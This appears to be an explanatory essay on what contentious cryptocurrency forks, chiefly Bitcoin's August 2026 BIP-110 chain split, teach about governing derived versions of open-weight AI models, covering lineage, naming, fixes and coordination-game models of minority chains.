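# What contentious cryptocurrency forks teach about governing divergent versions of open-weight AI models

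## Forks of a blockchain and derived versions of an AI model

A fork is a copy of a shared codebase, ledger or model that then changes separately from the original. The term comes from software, where programmers routinely copy and modify projects. It has a more specific meaning in cryptocurrency, because everyone who holds a currency relies on one record of who owns what, and a dispute over the rules can split that record in two. Ethereum's community split this way in 2016, and Bitcoin's in 2017 and again in 2026. AI models also fork when their makers let anyone download them, far more often and with much less argument. In both fields, people then have to settle which version counts as the original, who fixes each version and who is responsible when one does damage.

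### How a blockchain works

A blockchain is a ledger, or list of transactions, that many computers hold in matching copies without a central owner. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how a blockchain groups transactions into blocks, each with a header that contains a hash of the previous block's header. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from any data, and changing one bit of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. So if someone alters an old payment, that block's hash changes, the next block no longer matches it, and anyone with a copy can see the mismatch.

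A node is a computer that checks every block against the rules in its software, such as whether the owner of the coins signed the payment and whether the block is small enough. It discards any block that fails a check, and this needs no one else's approval because the person who runs the node chose its software.

Miners produce blocks by collecting waiting transactions and searching for a number that, when included in the block's header, brings the header's hash below a target value. Nobody knows a better method than guessing. In a toy version of the puzzle that Yaga and colleagues ran, an old computer needed 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds, while checking the answer takes a single hash. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks to keep the average near one block every ten minutes, and the winning miner earns new coins. The computing power that miners use for this is called the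 hash rate. According to *Block Chain*, a page of Bitcoin's developer guide, a miner who solves the puzzle can add a block only if the block is otherwise valid.

Most coin holders neither mine nor run a node. They use a wallet, which is software that stores the secret keys used to sign payments, or leave their coins with an exchange, a business where people trade coins for ordinary money or other coins. Each coin trades there under a ticker, a short code such as BTC. Exchanges also run nodes, which gives them more influence than their number suggests. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* (Ren Crypto Fish, Lee and Alden) points out that if a big exchange's nodes reject a miner's blocks, that miner's chain loses value.

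Two miners sometimes solve the puzzle at almost the same moment, and for a few minutes part of the network has one block and part has the other. As soon as a miner extends one of them, nodes automatically move to the longer branch, and any transaction that appeared only in the abandoned block goes back into the queue. According to Bitcoin Core Academy, a teaching site for developers, a node first checks every block against its own copy of the rules, then follows the valid chain with the most accumulated work. More work can therefore decide between two valid blocks, but it cannot make a node accept a block that its rules forbid.

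### Soft forks, hard forks and chain splits

Suppose a currency caps its blocks at 1 MB and some of its users want a different cap.

If they lower the cap to 0.5 MB, the example Yaga and colleagues use, every block that obeys the new cap also obeys the old one. A change like this, which tightens the rules so that older software still accepts new blocks, is a soft fork. If they raise the cap to 2 MB instead, an updated miner will sooner or later publish a block of, say, 1.5 MB, and every node without the update will reject it. A rule change that older software rejects is a hard fork, and everyone must update or end up on another chain.

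A chain split occurs when two groups extend incompatible ledgers that share a history. Either type of fork can cause a split, but neither has to. Manning's *Bitcoin upgrades*, a textbook chapter, explains that some nodes follow the strongest chain that is valid under the old rules, while others follow the strongest chain that is valid under the new ones. Whether a split results then depends on who has the hash rate.

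If the cap is lowered, a miner who ignored the update might publish a 0.8 MB block that exceeds it. If most of the hash rate enforces the new cap, a branch of small blocks soon overtakes the branch with the large one. Old nodes switch to it because it breaks none of their rules, so there is one chain again and the miner of the 0.8 MB block loses the reward. If only a minority enforces the cap, the branch with the large block stays ahead. Old nodes have no reason to leave it and updated nodes cannot join it, so the ledger stays split for as long as anyone keeps mining the small-block branch. Bitcoin split in August 2026 because only a minority supported a soft fork that temporarily limited non-financial data in transactions.

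The higher cap has the opposite effect. If most miners produce large blocks, their branch pulls ahead but nodes without the update reject it, so the chain splits if any miner keeps to the old rules. If only a minority produces large blocks, the old branch pulls ahead. Its small blocks are also valid under the higher cap, so the updated nodes drop their own large blocks and switch back to it. A group that wants to split permanently has to add another rule that makes the old chain invalid in its own software.

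A split lasts when the branch with more work contains a block that the other group's nodes reject. The labels "soft" and "hard" indicate which group is at risk of being left behind, but little about how strongly people disagree. Ren Crypto Fish and colleagues cite Bitcoin's 2010 hard fork, which added a new instruction to its transaction language, as an example of why a hard fork need not produce a second chain. Getting everyone to upgrade at once is harder now. By their figures, the median Bitcoin node has historically taken about 40 weeks to upgrade, and recently longer, which is one reason Bitcoin's developers generally prefer soft forks.

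After a split, anyone who held coins before it holds them on both chains. The standard example is Ethereum, where in 2016 an attacker took about $50 million of the chain's currency from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the chain. Most of the community moved to a hard fork that returned the money, and the rest kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic. Duplicate coins also create a risk of replay, in which someone copies a payment from one chain to the other, where it is also valid. Faridi (2026), in *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal*, lists replay among the risks of trying to revive the stalled minority chain from August.

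### Copies of software

Changing a blockchain's software does not necessarily change its ledger. Someone can rewrite large parts of Bitcoin's software and publish it under a new name without affecting the chain, as long as the rules for valid blocks stay exactly the same.

Open-source programmers have their own terms for forks. In *Forks*, part of his handbook on running open-source projects, Karl Fogel separates development forks from hard forks. In a development fork, a programmer routinely makes a public copy of the project, changes something and offers the change back. A hard fork in Fogel's sense is a social event in which some developers disagree with the project's direction and take a copy to build their own version. It has nothing to do with block rules, so "project split" is a safer name for it in a discussion of blockchains.

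Splitting a software project does less harm than splitting a blockchain. Two rival text editors can be installed on the same computer, and a user of one loses nothing when a neighbour picks the other. The harm falls mainly on the developers, who are divided between the two projects. Cryptocurrency users depend more on each other's choices, because a payment is worth something only if the recipient's node accepts it.

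### Open weights and the ways to derive a model

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from an open-source model, whose maker also releases components such as the code and training data, on terms that let people use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. People still disagree about which components must be released for a model to count as open-source. The weights are enough to make a derived version, because anyone who has them can run the model on a private machine and alter it without asking permission.

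A derived model is a model that someone makes from another one. Six methods account for most of them.

| Method | What the maker does | What remains of the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continues the training on new examples, such as legal documents | The same structure, with weights that have shifted throughout |
| Adapter | Freezes the parent and trains a small add-on set of weights | All of it, unchanged; the add-on does not work alone |
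| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them | A blend of every parent |
| Quantization | Rounds the weights to fewer bits, for instance from 16 to 4 | The same model at lower precision and a fraction of the size |
| Pruning | Removes weights or whole components that contribute little | Whatever the maker did not cut |
| Distillation | Trains another model to imitate the parent's outputs | Some of its behaviour, and possibly none of its weights |

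Most of this happens in public on model hubs, which are sites where people publish models under account names. Hugging Face is the largest. A published model usually comes with a model card, a file that describes the model and may list its parent, licence and limits.

Derived models can have children of their own, and a model's lineage is the chain or web of parents and children that links it to its origin. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the family of Granite 3.1, a language model published by IBM. Granite 3.1 had eighteen children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children, yet the family grew to 147 models over five generations, many of them made by people with no connection to IBM. A family without merges is a tree because each model has one parent,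 but a merged model has more than one, which makes the family a web.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, counted 2,142,823 public model repositories and 1,033,781 validated derivation links across all of Hugging Face in October 2025. They mapped these links to audit how licence terms survive from parent to child models. To find the links, they used the tags that uploaders fill in, then the text of the model cards, then hints in the repository names, such as an ending that marks a quantized copy. Compared with an AI judge's reading of 417 repositories, the method scored 94% on a measure that penalises both missed and false links, and about 85% when the type of derivation also had to match.

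Those are good scores for inferring ancestry, but a blockchain's ancestry doesn't have to be inferred. Every block contains the hash of its parent, so a node can verify descent by recomputing the hash. A model's weights contain no such pointer, so the record of its ancestry consists of what the uploader chose to declare and what an analyst can infer. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card.

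Derived models also differ from forked chains in a more basic way, because they do not have to agree with each other. Publishing a fine-tune of Granite breaks nobody's copy of Granite, so users do not have to choose a side or settle which version is the real one, as they might in a chain split. The branches also have little reason to come back together. A programmer can submit a few changed lines of code for a project to review, but fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so the parent's maker has no short list of changes to read and accept.

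### Two senses of "canonical"

People call a version canonical when they treat it as the original. A version can be canonical by rule or record, because some procedure picks it out, or by usage, because people mean that version when they use the name without qualification.

Bitcoin's software selects the valid chain with the most accumulated work, which is usually also the chain people mean by "bitcoin". But this procedure depends on a shared definition of "valid". Once two groups run different rules, each group's nodes correctly apply the same procedure and select different chains. Usage then determines which chain is called bitcoin, and some participants have far more influence over usage than others. Ren Crypto Fish and colleagues say that exchanges and other large businesses can define which fork is bitcoin through the software they run and the tickers they set. BlackRock's bitcoin fund,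 the largest of its type when they wrote, leaves that choice to its sponsor's discretion.

Fogel takes the strong view that usage alone determines which side of a software fork is the project. A project is a social concept, he argues, so when enough observers believe that one side is the project, that belief starts to be true. He allows one large exception: an organisation that owns the trademark or controls the website can usually decide which side is the project. In his best example, the version that gained users ended up with the original name. In the 1990s a group of developers split from GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run), and called their version EGCS. They never presented it as the official version, but it improved faster, and major distributors of operating systems began to ship it as their default. GCC's maintainers then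 adopted the EGCS code under the GCC name.

With AI models, the developer's published files are easy to find, but it is hard to observe which version people use. IBM's Hugging Face account shows which files IBM published as Granite 3.1. A person who reports using Granite may well be running a quantized copy made by someone IBM has never heard of, and no procedure will alert the user or IBM to the difference.

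### Fixes, names and harm

Diverging versions raise three practical questions. The first is who supplies fixes. A flaw in the original is usually also in the copies, and the person who finds it may have no way to reach them. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company hosting a closed AI model can repair it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update and cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

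Divergent versions also raise the question of who may use the original name. Users choose by name, so a version that keeps it inherits trust that its makers may not have earned, while one that loses it must rebuild trust from very little.

The last issue is who is responsible for harm. Coinbase, a large exchange, tells customers in its user agreement that it has no duty to support new forks and no liability for losses related to them. Responsibility is even less settled for open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues write that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies one for harmful purposes.

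## How miners, nodes and markets settled the Bitcoin split of August 2026

The Bitcoin split of August 2026 grew out of a long argument about what people may store on the ledger. Transactions can carry more than payments, and people have used them to store text, images and records that belong to other systems. Every node has to download this data. Some users call it spam, while others think anyone who pays the fee may use the space as they like. In 2025 opponents of the practice wrote a soft fork to restrict stored data, and on 8 August 2026 their nodes began to reject blocks from almost every miner.

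### Stored data and relay policy

Jameson Lopp, a co-founder of the custody firm Casa, tells the history in his *BIP-110 Post Mortem* (2026). He opposed the soft fork and ridicules its supporters, which may bias his account of their motives. His chronology starts in 2014, when Bitcoin Core, the software that most nodes run, began to relay small outputs marked with OP_RETURN. An output is the part of a transaction that assigns coins to someone, and OP_RETURN is an instruction that makes an output impossible to spend. Until then, people had hidden data in outputs that looked like ordinary coins, which nodes had to keep on fast storage indefinitely in case someone spent them. Nodes did not have to do this for OP_RETURN outputs, but Core's release notes still discouraged people from storing data in transactions.

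Two upgrades, SegWit in 2017 and Taproot in 2021, then made it cheaper to publish data in the part of a transaction that holds signatures and scripts, though neither was intended to do so. By 2023 people were using the space for inscriptions, which are whole images or texts stored on the chain.

The argument that followed depends on the difference between consensus rules and relay policy. Consensus rules determine which blocks a node accepts. Relay policy determines only which waiting transactions a node passes on to its neighbours, and each operator can set it differently. If a transaction violates most nodes' relay policy but no consensus rule, its sender can hand it directly to a miner, and every node will accept the block that contains it.

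Core's relay policy had long limited OP_RETURN outputs to 83 bytes. Version 30, released in October 2025, raised the default to 100,000 bytes but did not change the consensus rules. Defenders argued that miners were already including larger outputs, and that users who hit the limit turned to methods that burdened nodes more. Lopp's example is Citrea, a protocol that worked around the limit with unspendable outputs that nodes still have to store. According to The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026), opponents replied that the change encouraged spam and could let people store illegal material on the chain.

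Many opponents already ran Bitcoin Knots, a rival version of the node software with stricter relay filters. Its maintainer, Luke Dashjr, is also chief technology officer of Ocean, a small mining pool (a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards). But strict filters have a limited effect. In the summer of 2025, many transactions with fees below the usual relay minimum still reached miners. Lopp says a handful of well-connected nodes with looser settings were enough to carry them. Anyone who wanted to keep data out of Bitcoin therefore had a reason to change the consensus rules instead.

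### What BIP-110 would have changed

A Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, or BIP, is a design document that developers keep in a public repository. Dathon Ohm, a pseudonymous developer, proposed BIP-110 and credits Dashjr with the original draft. The proposal, *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (Ohm, 2025), sets out seven rules. The first limits new outputs to 34 bytes, or 83 bytes if they begin with OP_RETURN. The second limits most other pieces of data to 256 bytes, because Ohm estimates that modern compression can fit an image into 300 to 400 bytes. The other five close off parts of Taproot and features that developers had reserved for future upgrades. Coins from before activation are exempt, and all seven rules expire after 52,416 blocks, or about a year.

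Ohm's main argument is that someone who stores an image pays one fee to one miner, while every node operator downloads, stores and serves the image permanently without receiving any of that fee. A fee market cannot correct this, he argues, because the people who bear the cost are not party to the sale. Lopp disputes the size of the cost because Bitcoin already caps block size and nodes skip over stored data rather than checking it. The worst case he can construct is blocks of 4 MB instead of 2 MB, while hardware keeps getting cheaper.

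Critics also questioned whether the rules would work. Ohm concedes that nobody can stop data storage completely, because people can split a file into small pieces and disguise them as something else. He wanted to make data storage more expensive and signal that it was unwelcome. Three hours after Ohm published the proposal, the developer Peter Todd embedded its full text in a transaction that complied with its rules. In a report that Binance republished, Adam Back, chief executive of the Bitcoin company Blockstream, agreed that Bitcoin should be sound money but said the problem did not justify changing the consensus rules.

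### A threshold of 55% and no way to fail

Miners have usually activated a soft fork by signalling, which means setting a particular bit in the header of each block they produce to show that they are ready. Under the standard procedure, BIP-9, the new rules lock in if 95% of the blocks in a 2,016-block period carry this signal before a deadline. Otherwise, the proposal fails.

BIP-110 lowered the threshold to 55%, or 1,109 blocks of 2,016. Ohm justified this by arguing that the matter was urgent and the rules temporary. The lower threshold is riskier because a miner can signal support without running software that enforces the new rules. If one in ten signalling miners did so at the 55% threshold, only 49.5% of the hash rate would enforce the rules, and a soft fork that a minority enforces can leave the ledger split. At 95%, the same proportion of such miners would still leave 85.5% enforcing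 the rules.

BIP-110 also had no rule under which activation could fail. If miners had not reached the threshold by block 961,632, a mandatory signalling window would open and run to block 963,647. During that window, every BIP-110 node would treat a block without the signal as invalid, even if the block contained no stored data. Every block these nodes accepted would therefore carry the signal, so the final count could only be 100%. The seven rules would then lock in at block 963,648 and take effect at block 965,664. The only other possibility was that too few blocks would arrive to finish the window, and it would stay open indefinitely.

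### The precedent of 2017

In a user-activated soft fork, nodes enforce new rules from a fixed point, whether or not miners agree. Supporters of BIP-110 modelled their plan on BIP-148. In 2017, too few miners were signalling for SegWit, so some users installed BIP-148 software that would reject every block without the SegWit signal from 1 August. The code Ohm submitted to Knots, *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork, implemented as a modified BIP9 temporary deployment* (2025), refers to "BIP8/148-style mandatory signaling". *BIP-110 Is Dead*, a blog post by the company Bitcoin Well, describes the plan as a game of chicken that organisers expected miners to lose, as some people believe they did in 2017.

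Lopp objects that BIP-148 never took effect. Before its deadline, miners adopted BIP-91, a separate proposal that required SegWit signalling at a lower threshold than the original 95%, so BIP-148 nodes had nothing to reject. The episode is therefore some evidence that a deadline can help get miners to adopt a change, but it doesn't show what happens to users if miners don't adopt it.

Supporters also argued from incentives, and Lopp collects the argument from their articles. Signalling costs a miner practically nothing. If 55% of the hash rate enforces the rules, a miner outside that majority loses every block it produces, and each block earns 3.125 new bitcoins, far more than the fees from stored data. A rational miner will therefore signal before the deadline, and once signalling reaches 30% or 40%, the rest will hurry to join. On this view, low signalling in the months before the deadline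 means little, because each period is counted separately and nobody gains by moving early.

Most of these steps are sound, but the argument assumes that miners expect a majority to enforce. A miner who expects almost nobody to enforce has the opposite incentive, because it couldn't sell the reward from any block it added to the enforcing branch. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. Miners' expectations in August depended on whether exchanges and other large businesses were going to treat the enforcing branch as bitcoin.

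### Two blocks and a stall

In the last full period before the window, 51 of 2,016 blocks (2.53%) signalled. The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits* traced all 51 to Ocean, which mined 69 blocks (3.4%) in that period.

The pseudonymous developer 0xB10C ran a live view of more than fifty nodes on the day, and b10c.me's *BIP-110 monitoring stream* (2026) gives the times. At 19:33 UTC on 8 August, miners found block 961,631, the last one that both sides accept. Three minutes later, the large pool AntPool found a block at height 961,632 without the signal. Almost all nodes accepted it, but the BIP-110 nodes rejected it and waited. Only one chain was growing until 20:12, when miners on the BIP-110 side surprised many observers by finding a signalling block at the same height, which split the ledger.

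A group called the Roughnecks, mining through Ocean, found one block on the minority branch and a second at 21:49, when the main chain had reached block 961,638. About six hours later they stopped mining and advised anyone else on the branch to do the same. On Monday 10 August, with the main chain more than 250 blocks ahead, they announced that they would start again.

Accounts differ on how many blocks the branch produced, mainly because they were written at different times. Reports from 9 to 11 August give two. In *Brainstorming* (2026), a forum thread where network operators planned and logged their monitoring, 0xB10C records a third by 07:00 UTC on 12 August. Lopp counts four, all from the Roughnecks, who he says then gave up for good. A later document by Dashjr puts the last block under the old mining rules at height 961,639, for a total of eight. His group then restarted the chain with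 a different mining algorithm.

The split had no visible effect on Bitcoin's price. It was about $65,000 on the evening of the split and $64,208 on the Monday, up 0.6% on the week.

### The difficulty trap

The branch stalled because it inherited Bitcoin's difficulty, which reflected the whole network's hash rate. A branch that loses most of its miners must finish the current 2,016-block period at the old difficulty before its blocks become easier to find.

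With the full hash rate, miners find about 144 blocks a day. The expected wait for a smaller group is

days = blocks remaining / (144 × share of hash rate)

After its second block the branch needed 2,014 more to complete the period.

| Share of the earlier hash rate | Blocks per day | Expected time to the next adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 144 | 14 days |
| 3.4%, all of Ocean | 4.9 | 411 days |
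| 1% | 1.44 | 1,399 days, or 3.8 years |
| 0.15%, Dashjr's estimate for the branch | 0.22 | 9,324 days, or 25.5 years |

Forecasts of the wait therefore differed widely. Di Salvo's *BIP-110 Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Bitcoin Miners Refuse to Follow* reported estimates from under a year to decades. To finish in under a year, the branch would have needed more than 3.8% of the hash rate, which is more than Ocean's entire share. Six months before the split, Lopp predicted "nearly 3 years", based on a share of around 1% and one or two blocks a day. His prediction matches the upper end of that range, since two blocks a day requires a 1.4% share.

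Reaching the adjustment would not have solved the problem either, because Bitcoin's rules let difficulty fall by at most a factor of four at a time. With 1% of the hash rate, a block takes 1,000 minutes on average, and after the first adjustment it would still take 250. The next period would last almost a year.

The wait also discourages the miners who could shorten it. At $65,000 per bitcoin, the new coins in one block on the main chain were worth about $203,000, so anyone who found a block for the branch gave up about that much. Two weeks before the split, in a thread about a monitoring tool by orangesurf (2026), the developer Antoine Poinsot asked why any miner would spend that much to extend a dying chain. The miner also could not sell the coins earned on the branch quickly, because Bitcoin's rules lock a block's reward until 100 more blocks follow it, which takes 69 days with 1% of the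 hash rate. Payments on the branch confirm slowly or not at all, so merchants and exchanges have little reason to accept its coins.

### Which signs of support were reliable

Supporters of BIP-110 relied heavily on the number of nodes. In February 2026 about 7.5% of Bitcoin nodes signalled readiness for it, and all of them ran Knots. The number grew, and two days after the split 3,125 of the 27,046 listening nodes (11.6% of those that accept incoming connections) were stuck at the branch's last block. The branch had never had more than a few percent of the hash rate.

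Node counts are weak evidence because a node costs very little to set up. One person can run hundreds and pose as many people, which is called a Sybil attack. FOMO Daily's *Bitcoin’s anti-spam fight is starting to look like a governance crisis* relays Lopp's warning that a sudden rise in BIP-110 nodes looked like such an attack. An analysis that the exchange MEXC republished found signs that a small number of entities operated many of the BIP-110 nodes, with less concern about ordinary Knots and Core nodes. Neither account establishes how many people were behind the count. Even an honest count would be weak evidence, because it gives an exchange that handles thousands of customers' deposits the same weight as a hobbyist's spare computer.

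The operators of the stuck nodes suffered the clearest damage. Their machines showed no new blocks. Core nodes disconnect from neighbours that stay on an old chain, so the BIP-110 nodes also became isolated. One operator in the *Brainstorming* thread found that his node was connected only to other BIP-110 nodes and to machines that spy on the network. BIP-110's campaign site published instructions for leaving the branch.

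Miner signalling predicted the result much better. Supporters had theorised that low signalling was only strategic, which implied a late rush of signals, but no rush came. None of the first 113 blocks on the main chain after the window opened carried the signal.

If anything, Ocean's 3.4% share overstated support for BIP-110, since only 51 of its 69 blocks signalled. The pool lets miners assemble their own blocks, and CoinDesk's *This bitcoin miner rejected BIP-110* (2026) reported that one miner, Simple Mining, extended the main chain with a non-signalling block at height 961,634. For about 18 hours, Ocean's default settings also directed some miners to the BIP-110 branch while they believed they were mining on the main chain. The pool promised to refund them.

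Evidence from businesses and markets pointed the same way, though it was weaker than people sometimes suggest. Supporters compiled a list of businesses on their side, but critics found that many entries had no evidence. The only working prediction market on BIP-110 mostly gave it less than a 20% chance. That market attracted only 4.6 BTC in bets, or about $300,000 at the August price, so a few people could have moved the odds. In June, a supporter's website gave activation odds of more than 50%, but nobody had risked money on that estimate.

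Lopp also offered to bet through a fork futures contract, whose payout depends on what each side's coins are worth after a split, but nobody accepted. He takes this as proof that supporters lacked conviction, though some told him that gambling was immoral, which, if sincere, would also explain their refusal. In 2017, traders bought significant amounts of futures on a fork with larger blocks, which gave exchanges and miners a commercial reason to support it. By contrast, BIP-110 never had a price that could have attracted a miner from outside the movement.

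### Who left whom

Each side says the other left Bitcoin. The majority says AntPool's block obeyed all the rules Bitcoin had the day before, and that the BIP-110 nodes moved themselves onto another chain by adopting an additional rule and rejecting a block that broke it. The Defiant also says the majority chain changed no rules.

Dashjr gives the opposite account in *Draft BIP*. He says that BIP-110's signalling rule became part of Bitcoin at block 961,632, that nearly all miners deliberately broke it, and that they attempted a "hostile hard fork" by building on invalid blocks. He describes the majority chain as a separate coin, "Spamcoin", whose operators then persuaded users that it was Bitcoin. Ohm similarly accused the large mining pools of colluding in a secret hard fork against the node network.

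The definition of a hard fork, a change that older software rejects, favours the majority. A node left running since before BIP-110 existed would have accepted AntPool's block and every block after it. Dashjr's account works only if BIP-110's rule already applied to everyone on 8 August, including people who had never installed it, and the only basis for that was the proposal's own schedule.

A more serious argument for Dashjr's position is that users rather than miners decide what Bitcoin is. If every exchange, wallet and merchant had enforced BIP-110, the other chain would have failed even with a majority of the hash rate. Lopp agrees with the principle, and so does Todd, who wrote in The Defiant that BIP-110 could have succeeded with widespread consensus among economic actors. But they dispute that it had such support. The disagreement is therefore about which users count and how to count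 them. Dashjr pointed to community support for the proposal, while his opponents pointed to the businesses where people spend and trade coins.

### The argument over closing the proposal

The day after the split, developers began to argue about how the public record should describe it. In *BIP 110*, a message to the Bitcoin development mailing list, Jon Atack (2026), an editor of the BIP repository, proposed marking BIP 110 as closed. The repository's process allows anyone to propose this for a document no longer in active use and to make the change if nobody objects for four weeks.

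Greg Tonoski objected within half an hour. He said that BIP-110 had activated, that about 18,000 nodes were enforcing it, and that he was still accepting payments on his own node, though with longer waits between blocks. Anthony Towns, another developer, calculated that if the branch went four weeks without a block, its next difficulty adjustment would be about 150 years away. He suggested that the editors could wait 18 to 28 days after the branch's last block and then close the document. Mark Erhardt, an editor who goes by Murch, replied that BIP-110 had failed in both phases of its deployment and that the minority branch was now a "forkcoin" that did not belong in a repository about Bitcoin.

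In his last message in *BIP 110* (2026), Tonoski argued that the specification set no adoption criterion that BIP-110 could have failed. He was wrong that BIP-110 had activated, since its data rules would take effect only at block 965,664 and the branch had reached block 961,633. But he was partly right about the criteria. In a parallel GitHub discussion, jonatack's *BIP 110* (2026), the developer Sjors noted that the specification gave no natural date for declaring failure. Its deadline was a block height that the branch might never reach, and its own logic ruled out rejection.

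Atack first planned to label the proposal "deployed" and then "closed", because Knots had shipped the code and the repository's process seemed to require that order. Several developers said "deployed" would mislead readers about a soft fork that had never met its activation criteria on the majority chain. Atack worried that skipping a step would lead people to accuse the editors of abusing their position. Greg Maxwell, a long-time Bitcoin developer, thought that following the procedure too solemnly was the greater danger. The repository is "emphatically not the governance of bitcoin", he wrote, and if its editors act as if they owe each proposal a fair hearing, people will start to believe the editors have authority over Bitcoin.

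The editors moved the proposal straight to "closed" on the evening of 10 August, about two days after the split. The change did not affect which blocks nodes accepted. Another contributor had already asked them to delete the document (callebtc, 2026, *Remove BIP 110 following unsuccessful activation attempt*). Lopp was among those who opposed deletion, because he wanted people to be able to study failed proposals. Atack turned the request down, and the text of BIP-110 remains in the repository.

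## Why some minority chains survive

Whether a minority stays on its own chain after a split depends on how much its members prefer their own rules and how many others they expect to stay with them. A currency is more useful the more people accept it, so people on the smaller chain can pay fewer others, and each person who leaves makes the currency less useful to those who stay. Many Bitcoin forks have died this way. But Bitcoin Cash had a market price within days of splitting from Bitcoin in August 2017, and even the stalled BIP-110 branch began adding blocks again about three weeks after its miners gave up.

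### The tipping point

Suppose a currency splits into chain A, with the old rules, and chain B, with new ones. A user values A's rules at v_A and B's rules at v_B. Being on the same chain as everyone else is worth β, and being with only some of them is worth that share of β. If the user expects a share n of people on A and the rest on B, the user prefers A when

v_A + βn ≥ v_B + β(1 − n)

Collecting the β terms gives 2βn ≥ β + v_B − v_A, and dividing by 2β gives the tipping point:

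n* = 1/2 + (v_B − v_A) / (2β)

A user chooses A if they expect at least a fraction n* of the other users to choose it. For someone who likes both sets of rules equally, n* is one half, so they join the larger chain. A user who prefers B's rules by more than β has an n* above 1 and stays on B even if no one else does.

Two chains can coexist only if people disagree about the rules and so have different tipping points. If everyone's tipping point (n*) were 0.6, everyone would move to A if they expected 61% of users there, and to B if they expected only 59% on A.

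For example, let β be 10. Suppose 70% of users prefer the old rules (A) by 4 points and 30% prefer the new rules (B) by 6. The tipping point is 0.5 − 4/20 = 0.3 for the majority and 0.5 + 6/20 = 0.8 for the minority. If everyone expects each group to stay with its favourite, n, the share on A, is 0.7. The majority stays on A because 0.7 is above 0.3, and the minority stays on B because 0.7 is below 0.8, so nobody gains by moving alone. But the same preferences would also keep everyone on A, or everyone on B, if that were what everyone expected.

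A split can last even when every user would be better off without it. Suppose users place no value on the rules they like less. In the split, a majority user gets 4 points for the rules and 7 for the other users on the chain, or 11 in total, while a minority user gets 6 + 3 = 9. If everyone were on A, a majority user would get 14 and a minority user 10. But a minority user who moves to A alone gets only 7, so each waits for the others.

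In general, if a minority prefers its own rules by d, its members stay as long as they make up at least (1 − d/β)/2 of all users. They are better off apart than they would be if everyone used the main chain only when they make up twice that share, 1 − d/β. With β at 10:

| Preference for the minority's rules (d) | Smallest share that can hold together | Smallest share that is better off apart |
|---|---|---|
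| 2 | 40% | 80%, so no minority |
| 6 | 20% | 40% |
| 9 | 5% | 10% |

A small minority chain therefore survives only if its users strongly prefer it. The model also assumes that each person chooses only one chain, although a split gives existing holders coins on both. So n is best understood as the share of people who pay and trade on a chain, not the share who own its coins.

### What economists have proved

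Hurder (2018), in *Blockchain Upgrade as a Coordination Game*, presented a more general model that she developed with Barrera. Some users prefer the status quo and others prefer the upgrade, and the value of sharing a chain need not rise linearly with the number of users. She assumes that a chain without other users is worth nothing, however good its rules are. Everyone staying on the old chain is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by switching alone, and so is everyone moving to the new one. A split is an equilibrium only if each side has enough supporters. In a narrower range of cases, a split is also Pareto optimal, meaning that putting everyone back on one chain would leave at least one group worse off. In a still narrower range, it maximises the total value to users.

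In a talk on the same work, *Blockchain upgrades as a coordination game*, Hurder describes splits that are stable even though everyone regrets them. She also examined whether a vote beforehand could prevent such splits. Nobody leaves over a tiny change, whatever the result, while people split over a huge change anyway, and should. For changes in between, majority rule prevents some regrettable splits and causes others, as does quadratic voting, which also takes account of how strongly people care. She concludes that communities should pay as much attention to which proposals reach a vote as to how they count the votes. Her model assumes that voters ignore the possibility of a split, so its results are less reliable for a community that has already been through one.

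Miners have another reason to follow each other, because a chain pays them in its own coin. *The blockchain folk theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2018) models mining as a game between strategic miners. The "folk theorem" is the common belief that miners will keep to a single chain if news travels instantly and nobody tries to spend the same coins twice. The paper proves that this outcome is only one of several equilibria. A miner who expects all the others to abandon the latest block and build on an earlier one should do the same, since nobody will want coins earned on the abandoned branch.

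In the model, a lasting split also requires what Biais and colleagues call vested interest. Miners cannot spend their rewards immediately, so a miner who has earned coins on one branch wants that branch to stay active until the coins are sold. This helps sustain a split only if miners are large enough that their own leaving would affect the branch. That assumption was reasonable in January 2018, when the paper came out, because ten pools had about 95% of Bitcoin's hash rate.

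A shorter paper by the same economists, *Blockchains, coordination and forks*, works through an example with six miners. A block's reward is worth 1 if five or six miners work on the chain, 3/4 with four, 1/2 with three, 1/4 with two and nothing with one. New rules may bring a miner a private benefit, which multiplies the reward by 1 + b. If two miners leave for a new chain and four stay, a block is worth (1 + b)/4 to each miner who left, compared with 3/4 on the old chain. Leaving is worthwhile only if b is at least 2, so the new rules must at least triple the value of a block to these miners.

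Once the two miners have left, each depends on the other staying. If one goes back, the other is alone, and the coins both have earned on the small chain become worthless. Biais and colleagues conclude that private benefits can start a split and vested interests can maintain it after those benefits fade. They also prove that, whatever the private benefits, there is always one equilibrium in which all miners adopt the new rules and another in which none do. This result assumes that a lone miner earns nothing, which is a strong assumption but fits a coin that nobody else mines.

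### Bitcoin Cash and its difficulty rule

Bitcoin Cash launched on 1 August 2017 with a block cap of 8 MB, up from 1 MB, and without the SegWit upgrade. One of its main backers, Bitmain, made mining machines and ran a large pool. Bitmain also had the kind of private benefit that Biais and colleagues describe, because it owned a patent on ASICBoost, a shortcut that makes mining cheaper, and Bitcoin Cash avoided the limits that SegWit placed on using it.

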